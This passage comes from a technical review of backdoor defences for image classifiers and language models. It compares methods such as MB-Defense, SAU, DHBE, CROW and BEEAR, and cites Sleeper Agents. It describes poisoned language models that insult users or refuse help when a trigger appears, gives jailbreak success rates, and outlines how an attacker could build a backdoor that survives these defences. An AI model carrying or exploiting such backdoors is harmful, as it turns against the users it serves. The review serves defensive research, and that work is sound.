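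Kim and Lee tested four models with four triggers: a rare word, a sentence structure, an inserted sentence and a GPT-4o writing style. Each trigger made the model either insult the user or refuse to help. The attacker had poisoned 20% of the data, far more than in most tests of other defences. After MB-Defense, ASR was at most 3.7% in all 32 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour. Plain fine-tuning on the same 128 examples usually left most of the backdoor in place, although it nearly removed several backdoors triggered by writing style. MB-Defense also lowered the ASR of a trigger that could occur naturally, "As my personal assistant", from 83.5% to 0% for insults and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals.

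After the defence against insults, the strongest model, Qwen3-8B, answered between 76.6% and 81.2% of clean instructions correctly, noticeably below the 90.4% for a model trained on clean data.

The method is also fragile. Kim and Lee varied the number of planted triggers on Qwen3-1.7B, with insults as the attacker's goal. The table gives ASR in per cent, with the undefended model in the first row.

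| Planted triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 43.6 | 95.9 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 38.5 |

With six triggers, the defence made the rare-word backdoor more than ten times as successful as it was with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that the model learned a general rule of responding oddly to anything odd in a prompt. The jump between four and six triggers is so abrupt that the experiment needs repeating, preferably on a larger model.

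The choice of planted answers also matters. When Kim and Lee used ordinary sentences instead of random words on Llama-2-7B, the sentence-structure trigger still succeeded 80.3% of the time for insults, and the model answered only 22.0% of clean instructions correctly.

To check whether the planted and attacking triggers merge, they measured, after the planting stage, how each shifted Llama-2-7B's final-layer hidden state. They found the two directions in which the attacker's trigger caused the most variation and calculated what share of the planted triggers' squared shift lay along them. The average was 30% for insults and 38% for refusals. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 0.05%.

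A stricter control weakens this evidence for short triggers. Kim and Lee replaced the attacker's rare word with "zxfv", a string the model had not learned as a trigger. For insults, the shift caused by "zxfv" overlapped with the attacker's directions by 46.5%, slightly more than the 42.6% for the planted triggers. The model may respond similarly to any strange string, in which case the removal stage could work by training it to ignore strange strings in general. For sentence structure and writing style, the planted triggers overlapped 5 to 25 percentage points more than harmless paraphrases did, which fits the merging explanation better.

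Neither Lin and colleagues nor Kim and Lee tested an attacker who trains a backdoor to stay separate from planted triggers. Such an attacker could plant several decoy triggers while building the backdoor and penalise overlap between their hidden states and those of the real trigger.

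## Whether one method resists both noise and triggers

Training on a known, estimated or planted trigger can protect only against backdoors. A method that searches for harmful perturbations might also protect against adversarial noise, because both attacks may exploit directions in which a small change to the input moves the representation a long way. If so, training that removed every such direction would stop both.

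### The argument for a single defence

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, make this argument precise. Let $\mathcal S$ be a set of allowed changes to an image, such as all changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The backdoor risk $R_{\text{bd}}$ is the share of images outside the target class that the trigger sends to the target class, which is the attack success rate (ASR) as a fraction. The adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of the same images that at least one change in $\mathcal S$ makes the model misclassify. If the trigger's effect on every image belongs to $\mathcal S$, then

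$$R_{\text{bd}}\le R_{\text{adv}},$$

because the trigger is one of the changes that count toward the right-hand side.

A model that no change in $\mathcal S$ can fool is therefore immune to every trigger in $\mathcal S$, including any that an attacker has planted. But a model may ignore one trigger and still fail under many other changes in $\mathcal S$, so removing a backdoor doesn't ensure that the model resists noise.

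The inequality also gives no protection against triggers outside $\mathcal S$. Whether a trigger is small depends on how one measures it. The table gives the largest possible size of four changes to a 32 × 32 colour image with values from 0 to 1.

| Change | Largest change to one value | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 96 |
| 3 × 3 patch | 1 | 5.2 | 27 |
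| 5 × 5 patch | 1 | 8.7 | 75 |
| Overlay at 10% strength | 0.1 | 5.5 | 307 |

A 3 × 3 patch is about 32 times the size of the noise by the first measure, which most noise training uses, but less than a third of its size by the last. Training against noise of 8/255 therefore covers none of these triggers at full strength, although the network may generalise beyond the changes it was trained on.

The mismatch is worse for text, where slight movements of the token embeddings include neither an added phrase nor a changed sentence structure.

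### When noise training makes a backdoor stronger

Weng, Lee and Wu reported in 2020 that adversarial training could make a model more vulnerable to backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect as strengthening the model's memory of the trigger, and investigates how general it is.

ResNet-18 classifiers were trained from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data, using four kinds of adversarial perturbation. The first limited the largest change to any pixel value, and the second limited the Euclidean length of the noise. The third, spatial perturbation, moved pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The fourth limited the change in a network's internal activations, as an approximation of how noticeable the perturbation would be to a person.

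One attack added a 3 × 3 checkerboard to images already in the target class without changing their labels. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) rose with the noise budget and reached 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy had fallen to about 80%. This agrees with Weng's finding. At 16/255, however, ASR dropped close to zero, and clean accuracy was about 70%.

The rise probably occurs because the trigger and the picture's own content are competing clues to the label. Noise training makes faint visual details unreliable but hardly affects a black-and-white checkerboard. Noise of 12/255 can reduce the contrast between its squares only from 1 to about 0.91, so the patch becomes one of the most dependable clues to the target class. This doesn't explain the drop at 16/255, where the contrast is still at least 0.87. Perhaps the network was by then learning less about both the trigger and the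 rest of the picture.

The same kind of training worked well against a Blended trigger, which covers the whole picture. A budget of just 4/255 lowered ASR from 98.5% to 4.6%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 94.5% to 87.2%. Spatial training had the opposite strengths, lowering the ASR of a checkerboard patch from 100% to 3.0% but leaving that of a Blended trigger at about 80%. Gao and colleagues think moving the pixels breaks up the patch.

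The search for harmful changes mattered in both cases. Random spatial changes that reduced clean accuracy by about as much as the searched ones left the patch trigger with an ASR of 45.0%, and random noise left the Blended trigger with an ASR of 56.9%.

Gao and colleagues then combined spatial perturbations with noise of 2/255 in what they call composite adversarial training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 97.2% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, ASR fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, but clean accuracy fell by nearly 20 points and one Blended trigger still succeeded on 22.9% of images. Combining noise with the activation-based perturbation did not stop the patch attacks.

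These experiments show that adversarial training can stop a backdoor from forming if the training perturbations resemble the trigger. Gao and colleagues do not report accuracy under noise, so the experiments do not show that one model resists both threats.

Their test of an attacker who knows about the defence is also weak. The attacker made faint changes to the training images, computed to create a backdoor despite adversarial training. ASR stayed below 3% with the defence, but the same attack reached only 48.7% on models with no defence. The test also covered only noise training alone, not the composite method.

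### Removing backdoors with shared adversarial examples

Wei and colleagues use adversarial training to repair a model that already has a backdoor. Their defender has clean images, so the data contain no trigger for the model to rely on, whereas each pass over poisoned data can reinforce the backdoor.

Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) rests on a refinement of the inequality. If a trigger fools the poisoned model on an image and still works after the repair, the poisoned and repaired models must both give the same wrong answer, the one the attacker chose. A perturbation that fools only one model, or leads them to different wrong answers, can't be a working trigger. The defender can therefore concentrate on perturbations that cause the same error in both.

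Each round has two stages.

1. A five-step gradient search looks for a change to each clean image that makes the poisoned model and the model under repair agree on a wrong answer. Each value may change by up to 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.
2. Training lowers the probability that the repaired model gives to the poisoned model's wrong answer $\tilde y$. For an altered image $\tilde x$, the loss is $-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)\big)$. An ordinary classification loss on the clean images keeps the model accurate.

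SAU's second stage doesn't require the repaired model to classify the altered image correctly, because a different wrong answer also lowers the loss. SAU is therefore a weaker form of adversarial training, designed to break the link to the attacker's class rather than to resist noise in general.

Wei and colleagues tested each stage by replacing it with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. They used Tiny ImageNet, where the models' clean accuracy was about 56% before any defence. The clean accuracies below are averages over the three attacks. LF is an attack that uses a smooth trigger covering the whole picture.

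| Search | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended | ASR, LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | SAU | 51.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Shared errors | Ordinary | 37.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Any error | SAU | 52.9 | 28.6 | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| Any error | Ordinary | 46.6 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 13.7 |

Ordinary adversarial training, in the last row, removed much of each backdoor but left two partly active. Most of SAU's advantage comes from its search for shared errors. SAU's gentler training stage kept clean accuracy nearly 14 points higher than requiring correct answers on the same altered images did.

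SAU preserves clean accuracy but may lose accuracy on triggered images. In the main Tiny ImageNet test, the Blended trigger had an ASR of 0.06% after the repair, but the model classified only 25.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.3% of clean ones. The loss function may not be responsible for the whole gap, because the overlay hides part of each picture, which would hurt any model. Wei and colleagues call accuracy on triggered images "robust accuracy", a term that elsewhere means accuracy under adversarial noise, but their figures for it don't measure resistance to noise.

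SAU succeeded against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the trigger. WaNet's warping changed the most affected value by an average of 0.172 on CIFAR-10, within the search's limit of 0.2, and by an average of 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, above that limit.

This explanation is incomplete, because a BadNets trigger also exceeds the limit. A white square changes any value below 0.8 by more than 0.2, yet SAU reduced the ASR of BadNets to about 1% on both datasets. A faint version of the square may partly activate the backdoor, so the search could find it, while half-strength warping may not activate the backdoor at all. The inequality is guaranteed to apply to triggers within the search limit, but a repair can also succeed on triggers outside it.

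### A penalty that covers patches: DHBE

In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) measure a trigger's size by the sum of the absolute changes it makes to pixel values. On this scale, a 5 × 5 patch can change a CIFAR-10 image by at most 75, whereas they estimate the average distance between cats and dogs, the closest pair of classes, at 283. They conclude that a model can learn to ignore changes as small as a trigger's and still tell the classes apart.

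DHBE needs no clean data. It starts with a copy $S$ of the backdoored model $T$ and trains two generators alongside it. One produces artificial images $x$ on which the two models disagree, and the other produces 5 × 5 patches $p$ that change the copy's output as much as possible. The copy then minimises

$$\|T(x)-S(x)\|_1+\lambda\,\|S(x)-S(x+p)\|_1,\qquad\lambda=0.1.$$

The first term transfers the original model's skills. The second is a distance penalty on the class scores, much like logit pairing but with a patch instead of noise.

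The two terms can conflict. Once the copy has forgotten the backdoor, it disagrees with the original on exactly the images that carry the attacker's trigger, so the first generator's objective favours producing those images, which would train the backdoor back into the copy. This doesn't seem to have happened much in the tests. Across nine patch backdoors on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 87.3% to 1.6%, with no attack above 4.5%, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Plain fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images left an average ASR of 14.3% and lowered clean accuracy by more than four points.

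By DHBE's measure of distance, a limit of 100 would include both the 5 × 5 patch and noise of 8/255, so a model that was stable against every change within that limit would resist both. DHBE doesn't train for this, since its generator produces only small patches. Such stability would not be easy to achieve, because the limit would also allow an attacker to repaint any 33 pixels in the picture. Whole-picture triggers may also not be small by this measure, since a 10% overlay can exceed the estimated distance between cats and dogs.

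### Both threats measured on the same models

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) provides the most direct test. Its attack, Grond, uses a special kind of adversarial perturbation as the trigger, so adversarial training should have a good chance of resisting it. In tests of three types of image classifier on CIFAR-10, adversarial training significantly increased accuracy under PGD noise but did not reduce the attack success rate (ASR).

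Grond's backdoor also lacks the prominent neurons that some defences exploit. In other backdoored networks, these few neurons have unusually high trigger-activated change.

A model can score well against noise and still have a working backdoor. The inequality from the start of this section leaves two ways this can happen. If the trigger fits within the noise budget and succeeds on 90% of images outside the target class, at most 10% of those images can be truly robust, because the trigger is a permitted change that fools the model on the rest. Higher accuracy under PGD on those images would mean that the search missed a perturbation the attacker already knows. If the trigger exceeds the budget, accuracy under PGD does not measure resistance to it.

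This is one attack on small classifiers, so a method could still resist both noise and triggers. But it shows that noise robustness isn't evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

A model that scores well against triggers and noise separately might still fail when an attack combines them. Abbasi and colleagues argue that tests of backdoor defences should include such hybrid attacks, for example AdvTrojan. Suppose a trigger can move a repaired model's embedding 0.05 toward a rival class, and noise can move it another 0.05. Each shift is within the margin bound's allowance of 0.079 from the earlier worked example, but their total of 0.10 exceeds it.

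### Language models

For language models, the nearest equivalent of adversarial noise is a jailbreak prompt found by optimisation. Min and colleagues tested whether CROW, their layer-to-layer consistency penalty, helps defend against such prompts. They applied it to a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with no backdoor and attacked the model with nanoGCG, a light version of the greedy coordinate gradient search, using harmful requests from AdvBench.

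| Weight of the penalty, $\alpha$ | Jailbreak success (%) |
|---|---|
| No defence | 63 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 5.5 | 41.67 |
| 11 | 29 |

The steady fall suggests that the penalty is responsible, because all three defended models were fine-tuned on good examples, and with a weight of 1 this achieved very little. But nearly three in ten attacks still worked at the highest weight, which had noticeably lowered helpfulness in CROW's tests on code models. The gain is also much smaller than CROW's usual effect on backdoors.

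Since this model had no backdoor, the result can't show that CROW protects one model against both threats. Min and colleagues could have tested this directly by running the jailbreak attack on the backdoored versions of the same model that they had already repaired.

Min and colleagues cite an older paper, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), as evidence that neither fine-tuning nor adversarial training fully removes backdoors from language models. This counts against adversarial training as a general remedy. However, a later method, BEEAR by Zeng, Sun and colleagues, lowered the attack success rate from 47.1% to zero in its original tests on a sleeper-agent backdoor that made Mistral-7B write unsafe code.

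### Which threats each method has faced

The next two tables summarise the main results for each method. The figures are ASRs after the defence, in per cent, unless a cell gives another measure. "No result" means the experiments discussed so far don't cover the case, although others may. The first table covers image models.

| Method | Noise | Patch trigger | Whole-picture trigger | Attack built to survive the defence |
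|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE-4 | 32.4% accuracy at 4/255 | No result | No result | Noise only |
| CleanCLIP | No result | 6.4–86.8 | 0.0–91.4 | No result |
| PAR | No result | 0.1–50.1 | 0.0–37.3 | No result |
| GARD | No result | 0.1–0.8 | 0.0–0.9 | Below 1 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Accuracy rose in the Grond test | Near 0 to 100 | Near 0 to 38.0; no reduction for Grond | Below 3, but the attack was weak |
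| Composite adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | No result | 0.2–2.6 | 1.8–5.5 | No result |
| SAU | No result | 0.5–1.5 | 0.1–6.1; failed on WaNet with Tiny ImageNet | No result |
| DHBE | No result | 0.0–4.5 | No result | No result |

The second table covers language models and text classifiers.

| Method | Jailbreak prompts | Word or phrase trigger | Sentence structure or style | Attack built to survive defences |
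|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | No result | 0.0–9.2 in the original tests | 17.3 with altered labels, about 90 without (averages that include words and phrases) | 76.4–97.6 |
| CROW | 29 at best, on a model with no backdoor | 0.0–25.0 in the original tests | 15.6 with altered labels, about 90 without (averages that include words and phrases) | Untested by its developers |
| TICU | No result | 9.3 in one BadNets test | Up to 69.1 | No result |
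| MB-Defense | No result | At most 3.7 | At most 3.7 | No result |
| Activation consistency training | 13.5–72.4 | No result | No result | No result |

Ordinary adversarial training is the only method here with results for noise and triggers on the same models, and Grond defeated it. GARD has the best record against image triggers and trains on noise of 8/255 across the whole image, so it may well resist adversarial noise somewhat too. Running AutoAttack on GARD's repaired models would show whether it does.

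None of the FARE results above comes from an encoder with a planted backdoor. FARE's search resembles GARD's whole-picture search, which on its own stopped BadVision's faint trigger but not BadCLIP's patch. FARE would therefore probably weaken faint triggers and leave visible patches working, but this prediction is uncertain because FARE differs from GARD in using a frozen anchor, no captions and a smaller budget.

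If FARE started from a backdoored encoder, its anchor would come from that encoder too. Triggered images in the training data would then probably help preserve the backdoor, as they did with GARD.

### How far the reported rates can be compared

The ranges in the tables come from different models, datasets and attackers. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to be cautious about ranking methods from such figures. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, then ran about 2,800 successful experiments of their own, with five attacks on four types of image classifier.

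More than 73% of the papers tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% tested on the full ImageNet. Most used one to five attacks, usually old ones with visible triggers and altered labels. The measures Abad and colleagues list are mainly clean accuracy, attack success rate (ASR), certified accuracy, detection scores and running time, so tests of backdoor defences evidently don't normally include accuracy under a noise attack.

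The review is inconsistent about attackers who know the defence. Its introduction states that papers almost never test against them, but its count shows that about 58% of papers consider one. A paper can also consider such an attacker without testing against a strong one, as the weak attack on adversarial training shows.

Their experiments show that results from small datasets carry over poorly to ImageNet. NAD, a repair that uses a milder version of the poisoned model as a teacher, was among the two best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but it severely damaged clean accuracy on ImageNet. Only Metasift, which acts on the data before training, combined an ASR of 1% or less on ImageNet with clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. Some failures may be due to settings that suited smaller datasets, but a defender who relied on published settings would face the same problem.

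A defence that works against a difficult attack may also fail against an easy one. One method that groups training data by compatibility left plain BadNets with an ASR of 93.8%. Against Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels unchanged, the defences with the lowest ASRs reduced clean accuracy to single digits. Because a network that no longer recognises anything can have a low ASR, the ASR should be read alongside clean accuracy, which fewer than half of the papers in the review report.

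NAD's published results also vary widely on a single dataset. Against a Blended trigger on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues report an ASR of 97.7% after NAD, while Gao and colleagues report 10.0%. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data in the first test and 5% in the second. The repairs also differed in strength, since clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points in the first test and 5.1 in the second.

Yan and colleagues ran each competing repair at many learning rates and plotted attack success rate (ASR) against clean accuracy. Higher rates removed more of the backdoor but also reduced clean accuracy more, so a single pair of figures mostly reflects the learning rate a researcher chose. They also calculate ASR using only images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, whereas Wei and colleagues include every image outside the target class.

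Differences of a few points between papers tell us little, and even a gap of 80 points may come from differences in experimental settings. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, especially when the models have similar clean accuracy. Examples include the comparison of GARD with and without its patch search, and the finding that Grond's ASR stayed the same while accuracy under noise rose.
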